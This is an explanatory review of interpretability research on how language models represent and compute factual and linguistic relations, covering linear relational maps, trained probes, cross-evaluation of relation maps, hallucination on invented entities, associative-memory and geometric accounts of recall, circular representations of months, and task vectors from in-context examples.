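The lens makes its largest errors on relations with very few or very many possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues describe each relation by k, the average number of subjects per object. k is 189 for landmarks and their continents, and about 1 for capitals and for fathers.

A map can do well on a relation with few answers even when none of them is salient. A landmark's continent has a median rank of about 270 in the lens, yet the LRE is 92% faithful. The map only has to favour one continent over a handful of others. Merullo and colleagues dropped this relation because 74% of its answers in the dataset are Antarctica, so the 92% may overstate the map's success.

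The linear maps for the father, mother and chief executive relations do even worse than their lens scores predict. Each relation has hundreds of possible answers, and almost every subject has a different one.

The effect of k, the number of subjects per answer, seems to be separate from that of salience. By itself, k correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.36) and hardly at all with the lens score (0.09). Adjusting for k raised the correlation between the lens score and faithfulness slightly, to 0.76. But k can't explain the contrast between capitals and fathers, since it is about 1 for both. The two relations do differ greatly in their total number of answers, with 24 capitals and 968 fathers in the dataset.

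### Word forms and facts

The kind of relation matters too. Xia and Kalita found in their tests that affine maps work better for word forms than for word meanings and facts about the world. They also found that performance drops much less for word forms when the map has no constant b.

The constant and the matrix have different effects. A constant can move every output towards colours in general, which is often enough when a few colours account for most of the answers. It can't produce "children" from "child" and "women" from "woman", because each input needs its own output. In GPT-J, the matrix alone got both irregular plurals right. Xia and Kalita also tested Llama-7b in languages other than English. For the colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19%, the constant alone 45%, and the affine map 70%. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56%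 and the affine map 68%.

Some of the success on word forms may come from copying. "Consciousness" can begin with the same token as "conscious", so a map that returns its input would get the first token right. When Xia and Kalita examined the matrix's top predictions for nouns ending in "-ness", 35 of 48 were only the stem and 7 were the full noun. For plurals, all 42 predictions were the correct full form, so they don't have this problem. Xia and Kalita did not test causality for any of these relations.

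Relations between word forms might be close to linear because they pair words one to one. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) tested this idea on 40 relations in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*. They used GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, and RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two models that read text in both directions. They joined the vectors of two words end to end and looked for a matrix that maps the joined vector to zero if the relation holds and to a vector of length at least one if it doesn't. The error is the average squared length of the matrix's output for related pairs. It was zero for every relation between word forms, about 0.46 for encyclopedic facts, and between 0.81 and 0.92 for relations of meaning such as part to whole.

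The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because each matrix was scored on the same pairs it was fitted to. A GloVe vector has 300 dimensions, and the relations that derive one word from another average only 125 pairs. With fewer pairs than dimensions, some matrix will perfectly fit almost any one-to-one list, even one that matches words at random.

The errors on the other relations also follow partly from the pattern of pairs and not from the models. Write [Canada, French] for the joined vectors of the two words. Then

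[Australia, French] = [Australia, English] + [Canada, French] − [Canada, English]

All three pairs on the right are true, so the matrix must send them to zero. It must then send [Australia, French] to zero as well, which wrongly makes French a language of Australia. No choice of word vectors avoids this, so a relation can't be exactly linear in this sense if both sides have several partners. The standard for an LRE is easier to meet, since its output only has to match the model's single top answer. Rohweder and colleagues measured 100% faithfulness for the country-to-language relation on OLMo-3-7B, although they tested fewer than ten countries.

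### What a trained probe finds

The trained probe of Valer and colleagues, which found linear structure that the Jacobian method missed, works on questions with a fixed list of possible answers. From the hidden state s of a sentence, it gives each answer y a probability

q(y) = exp(w_y·s + b_y) / (sum of the same expression over all the answers)

with one weight vector w_y and one constant b_y per answer. Training adjusts these to bring q close to p, the probabilities that the model assigns when asked the question. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)) over the answers, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

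This is a stricter test than faithfulness. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.9 to "past" and 0.1 to "present", and the probe assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. The probe has the same top answer as the model, so it counts as faithful, but the divergence is about 0.23.

At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average divergence was 0.02 for tense, 0.04 for truth and 0.06 for the language of a sentence, compared with 0.57, 0.49 and 2.04 for a probe trained on shuffled sentences. The prompts may explain part of the Jacobian method's failure. The method needed a different template, and with that template the models sometimes gave the same few answers to nearly every prompt.

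A probe can match a model's answers closely even if those answers aren't accurate. Llama was no better at telling opinions from facts than always guessing the more common label, but the probe reproduced its answers with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.88. A match can also be trivial, because Gemma-2-2B gave almost the same probabilities for every sentence on that question, and a probe could match them by always predicting the same values.

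Language and tense were already linearly readable in the early layers, while truth and opinion were most readable in the middle layers. The divergence often rose again in the last layers.

Wording had a smaller effect, which varied by model. Valer and colleagues asked about truth using the answer pairs "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" and "Yes/No". Llama's results were nearly identical across the three pairs, while Gemma's differed considerably in early layers and converged by the middle layers. Asking in Italian instead of English what language a sentence was in lowered the F1 score from 0.98 to 0.90 in Llama and from 0.62 to 0.51 in Gemma.

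Whether a relation is linear therefore depends on the model, the layer and the prompt. The probe results don't show whether the hardest relations are linear, because the probe's questions had between 2 and 20 possible answers, far fewer than the hundreds of names that a map from people to their fathers has to distinguish.

### Does linearity depend on the model or on its outputs?

Two models can give identical probabilities but have different hidden states. A model scores token y after text x by the dot product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the final hidden state and g(y) is the token's unembedding vector. Doubling every f(x) and halving every g(y) leaves all the scores unchanged. So a relation could be linear in one model only because of the internal coordinates that model happens to use.

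Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, prove that under certain conditions it isn't. Write s+q for a subject s followed by a query q, such as "France" followed by "has the capital". The relation is linear if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every s,

f(s+q) = A·f(s) + a

Now take a second model with the same output probabilities for every text. In the simplest case, both models have hidden states of the same size, and the vectors of the first, for texts and for differences between tokens, span all the available dimensions. Earlier work had shown that the second model's states are then f₂(x) = M·f(x) for some invertible matrix M. Substituting gives

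f₂(s+q) = M·f(s+q) = M·A·f(s) + M·a = (M·A·M⁻¹)·f₂(s) + M·a

The relation is linear in the second model too, with M·A·M⁻¹ in place of A. The same argument works in the other direction, so the relation is linear either in all models with these outputs or in none of them.

The full theorem also covers models of different sizes whose vectors don't span the whole space. Such models can have parts of the hidden state that never affect the output, and these parts can differ between models in any way. The result then holds only if the relation depends entirely on the parts that affect the output.

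Where the theorem applies, linearity follows from the probabilities a model has learned. This fits an explanation based on training data, since the data shapes those probabilities. But the theorem doesn't predict which relations will be linear, and Marconato and colleagues leave open why linear relations arise. The theorem also concerns final-layer states, whereas LREs start from middle layers and tend to fail in late ones.

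A more serious limitation is that real models never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that two models can have nearly the same outputs without their representations being linearly related. They start with a model in which each text's vector is closest in direction to the vector of its most likely token. They then swap the token vectors and move each text's vector along with its token, keeping the angle between them. If the token vectors are long enough, both models give almost all the probability to the same token for every text, so the KL divergence between them is close to zero. Yet the text vectors are now arranged differently, and for some swaps no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

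Similarly, in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers that performed about equally well but had substantially different internal representations. They also define a stricter distance between models' outputs, based on the logarithms of the probabilities. Models that are close by this measure are guaranteed to have similar representations. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues did not test whether the same holds for relations in language models.

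## Do these matrices capture the relation or only the kind of answer?

An LRE computed from landmarks and their countries might represent the relation located-in, or it might simply return the country most closely associated with any input, whether a landmark, a dish or a language. Either kind of map would get the same score on landmarks. To distinguish them, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each LRE to the subjects of other relations in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. They concluded that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as "country of X", rather than particular relations.

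### Testing each map on every other relation

Christ and colleagues test this with cross-evaluation, which produces a table of accuracies. The entry in row j and column l is the accuracy of relation j's map on the subjects of relation l, so the diagonal holds each map's score on its own relation. The 47 relations collected by Hernandez and colleagues give 2,209 scores. Christ and colleagues score against the true object, so a map can lose points simply because the model hasn't learned a fact.

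In GPT-J, most of the 47 maps did best on their own relation. When maps were tested on other relations, most scores were near zero, but several were above 70%. Three of the relations link occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics to the gender stereotypically associated with them. The maps for these relations each scored about 65% on all three, and the occupation map did better than the characteristics map on characteristics. These relations have only two possible answers, so a map that always gave the same gender would get about half the answers right, or more if one gender is more common in the data.

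Christ and colleagues built a set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. The maps from landmarks to countries and from languages to countries worked on each other's subjects, as did the maps for antonyms of nouns and of adjectives. Scores were zero between groups of relations with no common property. The same groups appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

Some blocks don't reflect a shared meaning. The map from theorems to the mathematicians they are named after also works for chips and their manufacturers, probably because the subject's name often contains the answer and the map only has to copy it. The map for a word's first letter works for superlatives, many of which begin with the same token as the plain adjective.

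The kind of answer doesn't fully predict the blocks either. Christ and colleagues expected all their gender relations to form one group, but they split into two, one for roles, such as occupations, and one for names, such as actors' and athletes'. The answers are "man" and "woman" in both groups, so these maps depend on the type of subject as well as the type of answer. The relations about age didn't form a group at all.

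### Compressing 47 matrices into one small network

If maps overlap, storing each one separately is wasteful. The 47 GPT-J matrices have about 788 million entries in total. Christ and colleagues replaced them with an order-3 tensor network. An order-3 tensor is a three-dimensional block of numbers, which one can picture as a stack of matrices. The simpler of their two designs builds a relation's matrix as follows:

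1. Start with an embedding of the relation, a vector of 4,096 numbers computed from its name or prompt. A shared matrix shrinks it to a few numbers, say six: w₁ to w₆.
2. Use these numbers as weights to add up six small matrices, C₁ to C₆, each perhaps 100 by 100. The stack of small matrices is the core, and every relation uses the same one.
3. Multiply by two more shared matrices. P_in reduces a subject's hidden state to 100 numbers, and P_out expands the result to 4,096.

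relation's matrix = P_out · (w₁C₁ + … + w₆C₆) · P_in

At these sizes, which were among those searched, the network has 4,096 × (100 + 6 + 100) + 100 × 6 × 100 = 903,776 parameters. An extra input fixed at 1 supplies the constant b.

Christ and colleagues trained the network by freezing the language model and adjusting the shared parts to make the correct first token more probable. Networks with fewer than a million parameters outperformed the 47 separate matrices, which averaged 41%. That comparison is uneven because each separate matrix came from the Jacobian at only eight examples, while the networks trained on the true answers. The networks also outperformed separate low-rank matrices trained in the same way, which is a fairer comparison.

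Compression alone is weak evidence for the property-extractor reading. The 47 original relations overlap little in cross-evaluation, yet their maps compress well. The maps must share some structure other than a common type of answer, but Christ and colleagues don't identify it.

The networks did less well on facts left out of training. They averaged 42% across the 79 relations, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. They beat that guess on 49 relations, tied on 8 and did worse on the other 22.

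A harder test leaves whole relations out of training, and the network has to build a matrix for each one from its embedding. On 15 of 20 held-out language relations, the network did better than always guessing the most common answer. But it succeeded only where the matrix of some training relation would have worked about as well, so in effect it was selecting an existing property extractor.

Arithmetic gave a very different result. Christ and colleagues used 50 relations, such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", and held out a quarter of them from training. Accuracy on the held-out relations averaged 96% over three runs. This is possible partly because the matrix depends linearly on the relation's embedding, so if the embedding of "plus 6" lies midway between those of "plus 5" and "plus 7", its matrix will be the average of theirs. Language relations have no such orderly spacing, at least not in a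 sample of 79. When Christ and colleagues gave the arithmetic relations random embeddings, the network could still memorise its training facts but did far worse on new ones.

### When do two relations need different maps?

The map for "country of X" doesn't distinguish the capital-to-country relation from the food-to-country relation. No capital is a food, so one map can serve both relations without error. Cross-evaluation shows that the two relations' maps are interchangeable, but it can't show that the model confuses the relations.

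A relation needs its own map when the same subject has two different answers of the same kind. The capital of Australia is Canberra and its largest city is Sydney, so a single map for "city of X" must get one of them wrong. The arithmetic relations also give different numbers for the same subject, since 13 plus 6 is 19 and 13 minus 3 is 10. They show that affine maps can tell such relations apart, but not that GPT-J uses such maps, because the network learned the maps from the correct answers.

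The ideal test among people would compare fathers with mothers, because the two relations share 748 subjects in the dataset and every answer is a person's name. But both maps are so unfaithful that there is almost nothing to compare. Rohweder and colleagues instead compared capitals with largest cities, using the 22 countries mentioned earlier where the two differ. They combined the matrix from one relation's map with the constant b from the other's, and did the same for the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes.

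| Correct answers | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country to largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete to position (24) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete to sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The relation seems to come mostly from the constant. A map that combines the matrix for largest cities with the constant for capitals still outputs capitals. But the constant alone, without a subject, doesn't give the correct capital for any country.

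For example, suppose that multiplying Australia's hidden state by either matrix adds 2 to the scores of both Canberra and Sydney and nothing to the score of Paris. The constant for capitals adds 1 to Canberra and Paris, so Canberra wins with 3, ahead of Sydney with 2 and Paris with 1. The constant for largest cities adds 1 to Sydney and Paris, so Sydney wins. In this example, the matrix raises the scores of cities associated with the country, and each constant raises the scores of one kind of city.

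On this account, Christ and colleagues are right about the matrix, but the whole map can still express a relation. The matrix isn't completely generic either. When Rohweder and colleagues also tried one computed from a prompt about currencies, the map produced only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The evidence is limited because it includes only one pair of relations with answers of the same kind, and Rohweder and colleagues chose β partly on the same subjects. The division also doesn't hold for word forms, where Xia and Kalita found that the matrix alone could turn "child" into "children".

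*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds a similar division of labour among attention heads. Relation heads attend to the words for the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of sports. Subject heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes, including ones irrelevant to the question. Other heads attend to both, and MLP layers also promote many of the relation's possible answers. Each mechanism supports some wrong answers, and the model does best when their contributions are added together.

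Some parts of a model do seem to be specific to a relation. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in the MLP layers of Llama-2 7B and 13B. For each of 12 relations, they ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about others. They then set the top 3,000 neurons to zero (the 7B model has about 836,000). This lowered accuracy for most relations, even on facts about entities not used to choose the neurons, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

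However, these neurons aren't exclusive to one relation. The father and mother relations share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, although this may be partly because they have many subjects in common. Relations with the same type of subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters, also overlap considerably, as do relations with the same type of object, such as chief executives and fathers. Since the neurons respond to prompts that state the relation, they may help the model recognise what is being asked rather than compute the answer from the subject.

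### Invented entities and fabricated answers

A map that returns something of the right kind for every subject will also return something for a subject that doesn't exist. Lu and colleagues proposed that this contributes to hallucination (made-up answers). If a relation is close to linear, the model can easily produce a plausible object even when it has no information about the subject. The model lacks this shortcut for nonlinear relations, so it may be more likely to answer "I don't know."

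To test this, they built SyntHal, a benchmark with 15 factual relations and 200 invented subjects for each. One question is which country Tedoso Hall is in. The model should decline to answer, so any specific answer, such as "United States", counts as a hallucination. They tested the same four Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models as in their regression comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each response as a refusal or a hallucination, and its labels matched human labels on all 200 responses checked.

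They measured linearity on real facts. For each relation, they fitted an affine map by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and calculated, for facts not used in the fit,

Δcos = average of [cos(W·s + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

Here o is a hidden state taken from the object's tokens, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The score is high if the map turns the subject's vector towards the object's. Across relations, the score correlates with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90.

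All four models fabricated answers more often for relations that were more linear, with correlations from 0.58 in Llama to 0.84 in Mistral. In two larger Mistral models, the correlations were 0.90 (24 billion parameters) and 0.58 (123 billion).

Lu and colleagues also examined 13,960 answers that didn't match the dataset, all about real entities. About 81% were plausible answers of the right type, such as the wrong country for a landmark. The share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. The scoring rule probably accounts for part of this, because it doesn't count an invented person as a plausible father, even though the answer is a person's name. Models can easily make up a name when guessing a father, which is one of the least linear relations, but they will nearly always name a real country when guessing a country.

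Several controls make the main result for invented entities more credible:

- A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only 5 of the 3,000 invented subjects.
- The correlation stayed positive in every model whichever relation Lu and colleagues left out.
- It remained at about 0.7 in the pooled data after adjusting for the length of the prompt or name, or for how much the name sounded like a real entity.

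The number of possible answers is harder to rule out as an explanation for the link between linearity and hallucination. A model can guess a continent more easily than a chief executive, whether or not it uses a linear map. Linearity still predicted hallucination after adjustment for most measures of the answer space, such as the share of the most common object. But the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.088) after adjustment for the effective number of objects, which counts rare answers less than common ones. With only 15 relations, the two explanations are hard to separate.

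The effect also depends on the instructions. The main prompt asked for a short phrase, which may encourage guessing. Without that instruction, the correlation held in three models, but Llama almost stopped hallucinating. When the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, hallucinations fell to zero or nearly zero in three models and to 4% in Mistral, and the correlation disappeared.

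Lu and colleagues say that their results don't demonstrate a causal mechanism. They never applied the fitted maps to the hidden states of the invented subjects, so it's unknown whether the map for landmarks would return "United States" for Tedoso Hall. Even if it did, only an intervention, such as the edits used to measure causality, could show that the model relies on such a map.

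## How does a model compute relations that no single matrix fits?

GPT-J can name dozens of chief executives, but Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps reproduced almost none of those answers. Researchers have proposed several other ways a transformer might compute such relations, some based on proofs about small networks and others on experiments with trained language models. A single model may use more than one of them, since a transformer adds together the outputs of many components.

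### Looking facts up in the weights

A model could simply store each fact separately, as in a table. An associative memory does this with a matrix. Give every input x a vector e_x and every output y a vector u_y, all of length one. To store the pairs (x, f(x)), add up one small matrix per pair:

W = sum over x of u_f(x)·e_xᵀ

Multiplying W by the vector of an input z then gives

W·e_z = sum over x of (e_x·e_z)·u_f(x)

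Suppose the memory holds France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo, with France at (1, 0) and Japan at (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the two country vectors is 0.6, so a query with Japan returns Tokyo's vector with weight 1, plus interference from Paris's vector with weight 0.6.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves how many pairs of random vectors a matrix can store before interference causes errors. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√d, so each stored pair disturbs the score of another answer by about (1/√d)·(1/√d) = 1/d. The disturbances have random signs, so N of them add up to about √N/d, which stays below the correct answer's score of 1 until N approaches d². Up to logarithmic factors, the matrix can therefore store as many pairs as it has entries, provided that every input has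 a different output.

An MLP layer can reduce the interference. In the proof, its nonlinear function in effect raises each dot product e_x·e_z to a power. The third power, for example, shrinks 0.6 to 0.216 but leaves 1 unchanged. The MLP's capacity is also proportional to its number of parameters.

The nonlinearity also lets an MLP respond to the combination of a subject and a relation. If attention adds the vectors for France and capital-of at the last token, a matrix can only return W·France + W·capital-of, so France contributes the same vector whatever the relation is. Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts whose subject and relation were mixed in with irrelevant tokens. The number of facts the networks could store grew in proportion to their total number of parameters, and attention parameters could partly replace MLP parameters.

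Capacity alone therefore doesn't explain why linear maps fail to match companies to their chief executives. A matrix of GPT-J's size has nearly 17 million entries, enough to store a very long table. But a linear map has to work for new subjects, and knowing one company's chief executive doesn't help predict another's. Whether large language models store facts this way is still unknown, because the proofs and experiments cover only tiny networks, mostly with random vectors.

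### Storing the answers with the subject

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a model that stores facts in the subject's vector. In its main proof, this vector has one block per relation, and each block encodes the answer for that relation. A small MLP then selects the block for the relation in the question.

For example, let France have the block (1, −1) for its capital, Paris, and the block (1, 1) for its language, French. For each number v in a block, the MLP computes

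max(0, v − g) − max(0, −v − g)

where g is 0 for the requested relation and at least 2 for all others. With g = 0 this returns v itself. With g = 2 it returns 0 for both 1 and −1. A question about the capital therefore leaves (1, −1) and erases the language.

Once the relation is fixed, this computation is linear, because it only copies one block. Switching between relations requires the nonlinearity. If real models worked exactly like this, a suitable matrix would exist for every relation, including the chief executive relation, and the low LRE scores would reflect a poor estimate of that matrix.

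In the proof, the codes need only 6·log₂N numbers per relation to tell N answers apart, or 72 for 4,096 answers. Using these codes saves little memory overall, because it moves the facts from the MLP into the table of subject vectors.

One-layer transformers learned a similar solution from random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, they reached perfect accuracy with vectors of 128 numbers, while networks with fixed random subject vectors needed 512. The researchers then froze a trained MLP, invented new facts, and calculated subject vectors that encoded the new answers in the same linear form. The MLP picked out many of the new answers without further training, so it had learned to select an answer from the subject's vector rather than look up particular facts.

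When the vectors were too small to hold everything, the networks' wrong answers were mostly other attributes of the right subject. At 48 dimensions, these made up 84% of errors, compared with 39% in networks with fixed vectors and similar accuracy. Early in training, Nichani and colleagues' networks instead ignored the subject and guessed among the answers that fit the relation. The wrong answers that Lu and colleagues collected from real models, such as the wrong country for a landmark, look more like these guesses. The comparison is loose because all relations in the geometric experiments drew their answers from a common pool.

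The paper also looked for linear codes in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. For each of 42 relations, it trained an affine probe to turn the subject's hidden state towards the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. On subjects left out of training, the probes at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B gave the right token for 65% of facts about people, 51% about companies and 40% about films.

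Hernandez and colleagues had found no such linear link to the unembedding vectors. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* attributes the difference to its larger training sets and its loss function, which scores a vector by its direction and ignores its length. With a squared-error loss, the probe's outputs shrank towards zero. The LRE also predicts a different target, the model's last hidden state.

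The results also depend on which relations are tested. Many of the 42 have few possible answers, such as a person's gender or century of birth, and none concerns a person's parents. On a separate set of facts drawn from Wikipedia, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B were right 86% of the time for languages spoken but only 35% for place of birth. The small transformers are the only models in which the paper tested whether the network uses the codes.

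### Adding up partial evidence

A model can also reach an answer that none of its components identifies alone. *Summing Up the Facts* illustrates this with a rule for multiples of six. Every number starts at −1.5 points and gains one point if it is even and another if it is divisible by three. Only multiples of six end up above zero, although neither test is enough to identify them.

Factual recall can work in the same way. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", heads that attend to the subject add a total of 2 points to the scores of both "Italy" and "Rome" (the numbers here are invented). Heads that attend to the relation, together with the MLP layers, add 1.5 points to "Italy", "Spain" and other countries. "Italy" then has 3.5 points and "Rome" has 2. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so this 1.5-point lead makes "Italy" about 4.5 times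 as likely as "Rome".

The researchers looked for such contributions in Pythia-2.8b, an open model, by calculating how much each attention head added to each answer's score and dividing that amount among the tokens the head attended to. They called a head a subject head if it drew at least ten times as much of the correct answer's score from the subject as from the relation, and a relation head if the ratio was reversed. One subject head added to the score of "basketball" even when the prompt was about which country Michael Jordan was from. Patching the main relation heads did not lower performance on average, which suggests that their output doesn't depend on the subject.

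Nichani and colleagues prove that sums of this kind can be enough. In one of their constructions, attention maps the subject to the set of all its answers and the relation to the set of all its answers, and only the correct answer is in both sets. The proof requires that no two relations share any answers. Otherwise, the sets could overlap in more than one answer, for example when the founder of one company is the chief executive of another.

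Summing the outputs of attention heads explains why linear maps fit some relations better than it explains why they fail on others. If the attention weights are the same for every subject, subject heads apply a fixed matrix to the subject's state and relation heads add a constant, which gives the W·s + b of an LRE. The sum no longer matches an LRE when the weights vary with the subject, or when information about the subject has already spread to the words of the relation. The evidence for this account comes from a small handwritten dataset, and preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

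### Months on a circle

Some relations have a regular structure that a model could use. For example, if the months lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart, with January at (1, 0), then April is at (0, 1) and July is at (−1, 0). Moving forward is a rotation, as on Paccanaro and Hinton's circle of digits. "Three months later" rotates the circle by 90 degrees, which sends any point (x, y) to (−y, x). No fixed offset can do the same, because going from January to April adds (−1, 1) and going from April to July adds (−1, −1).

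A matrix therefore fits "three months later", but not a question in which the number of months also varies. Adding an angle b to an angle a gives

cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b

and these products are not linear in the two inputs together. Small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like a clock, do learn to combine angles.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months as points arranged in circles. They also tested models on prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly. GPT-2 answered 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions correctly, so having the circles isn't enough for a model to do this arithmetic.

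Engels and colleagues tested whether the larger models use the circle. They moved the hidden state of a day or month to the position of a different one on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. The models evidently read the starting day or month from the circle, but they might do the arithmetic some other way.

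*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months using ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The researchers showed this by patching parts of the hidden state at layer 18 between month questions and ordinary sums. A patch from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February", and a patch from the August question into a sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. The patched model also gave different numbers for 3 and 15, which a rotation around a circle of months would put at the same point, March.

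The computation is still a rotation, but on circles whose periods suit base 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had earlier reported that language models represent numbers as a helix with such periods. The circle with period 10 has the same spacing as Paccanaro and Hinton's, so adding the angles of 6 and 8 gives the angle of 4, the last digit of 14. Circles with other periods, such as 2, 5 and 20, narrow down the number further.

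Feucht and colleagues traced most of layer 18's part in the addition to 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's total. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other MLP neurons left it at 86%. The model used the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays and hours. How it turns a sum of 14 into February is unknown. The study covers only one model and only questions that count forwards.

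For weekdays, Llama-3.1-8B also seems to use seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, rather than a continuous scale. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle tracked time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B for phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy". Moving Wednesday's state halfway to a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction off the circle moved it by one to two hours. Steering steadily around the circle in an early layer also changed the output in seven steps rather than smoothly.

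### Separate features for the operation and the word

A request for the opposite of "small" has three parts: an operation (antonym), a word to apply it to ("small") and a language for the answer. To study such prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to represent one concept, and traced how they influence one another. According to ht0324, in a review also titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers could swap each part separately: antonym for synonym, "small" for "hot", or one language for another. Swapping only the word should change the answer from "large" to "cold".

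Willison (2025) notes in the blog entry *27th March 2025* that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, so it doesn't seem to store antonyms separately for each language. But swapping parts of these circuits isn't entirely clean, because an intervention could need about four times the usual activation, according to ht0324.

Within such a circuit, the step from a word to its opposite might be nearly linear. A forum post, *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, examined single attention heads that promote antonyms in 13 models. The largest eigenvalues of the top-scoring heads' matrices nearly always had negative real parts. A matrix reverses a vector that lies along a direction with a negative real eigenvalue. If "small" and "large" point opposite ways along such a direction, the head turns one towards the other.

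### What the accounts predict for chief executives

Suppose a model must store the names of the chief executives of 10,000 companies, each drawn from 10,000 possible names. If the pairs follow no pattern, Nichani and colleagues prove that this takes at least 10,000 × log₂10,000, or about 133,000, bits. Storing which of seven continents each company belongs to would take about 28,000 bits. A lookup table therefore grows quickly with the number of companies but only slowly with the number of names. A model without enough space for every pair should store the most common ones, so it should fail first on obscure companies. A linear map fitted to some companies should also fail on the others, unless the model has already looked up the name and written it into the company's hidden state.

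The geometric account predicts that a map fitted to enough companies will work on new ones. Encoding one name among 10,000 takes only about 80 numbers. Chief executives rank poorly in Rohweder and colleagues' lens, but that doesn't rule out the prediction, because the lens is not fitted to the relation and could miss such a code.

If a model recalls facts by adding partial evidence, it should have difficulty when the answer is one of thousands of names, as with a company's chief executive. Relation heads can favour names of people over names of cities, but they can't do much to pick out one person. Subject heads have to do that, and they also promote other people connected with the company, so the model should tend to confuse the chief executive with the founder. Chief executives have no cyclic order, so the model can't use a circular representation to find the name. If the model represents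 the company and the role as separate features, researchers could change each independently, but this wouldn't show where the model stores the name.

Fitting a map on thousands of companies and testing it on others would help show whether the model uses a lookup table or a geometric code. The closest test is in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, whose probes covered each company's main founder. But the paper averages its company results over six relations, including easier ones such as industry and country, so the score for founders alone is unknown.

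## How do examples in a prompt become a vector that carries a function?

A prompt can convey a relation through examples alone, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". A model that answers "Yellow" has picked up the relation from the examples, with no change to its weights. The model learned the colour of corn in training, and the examples only determine which fact about corn it gives.

In October 2023, two groups independently reported that a single vector in a model's middle layers can carry the function shown by a prompt's examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023) copied a hidden state from a prompt with examples into a prompt without them. Todd, Li and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023) built a vector from the outputs of a few attention heads.

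### Separating the task from the query

Let S be the examples in a prompt and x the query, here "Corn". Hendel and colleagues proposed that the model works in two steps. The early layers turn the examples into a vector θ that doesn't depend on the query, and the later layers apply it:

θ = A(S), then answer = f(x; θ)

An ordinary run can't confirm this, because the two steps may overlap. The hidden state at the last arrow can draw on "Corn" in the early layers, so it might already contain the answer. The later layers can also attend to the examples again, so they might not need θ. The experiment rules out both possibilities:

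1. Run the model on the examples with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and save the hidden state at the last arrow after some layer L. This is θ.
2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, overwrite the hidden state at the arrow with θ after layer L, and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now answers "Yellow", the task must have come from θ, because the second prompt has no examples. The answer can't have come from θ, because the first prompt never mentioned corn.

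Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with single-token answers and on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, choosing the best L for each model on separate data. Middle layers worked best. On average, the patched models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples, while the same models without examples or a patch reached only 10 to 20%. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B:

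| Task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Query with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| English to French | 15% | 70% | 84% |
| Last letter of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |

Smaller models sometimes did much worse. Pythia 2.8B translated 76% of English words into Spanish correctly with examples, but only 26% with the vector.

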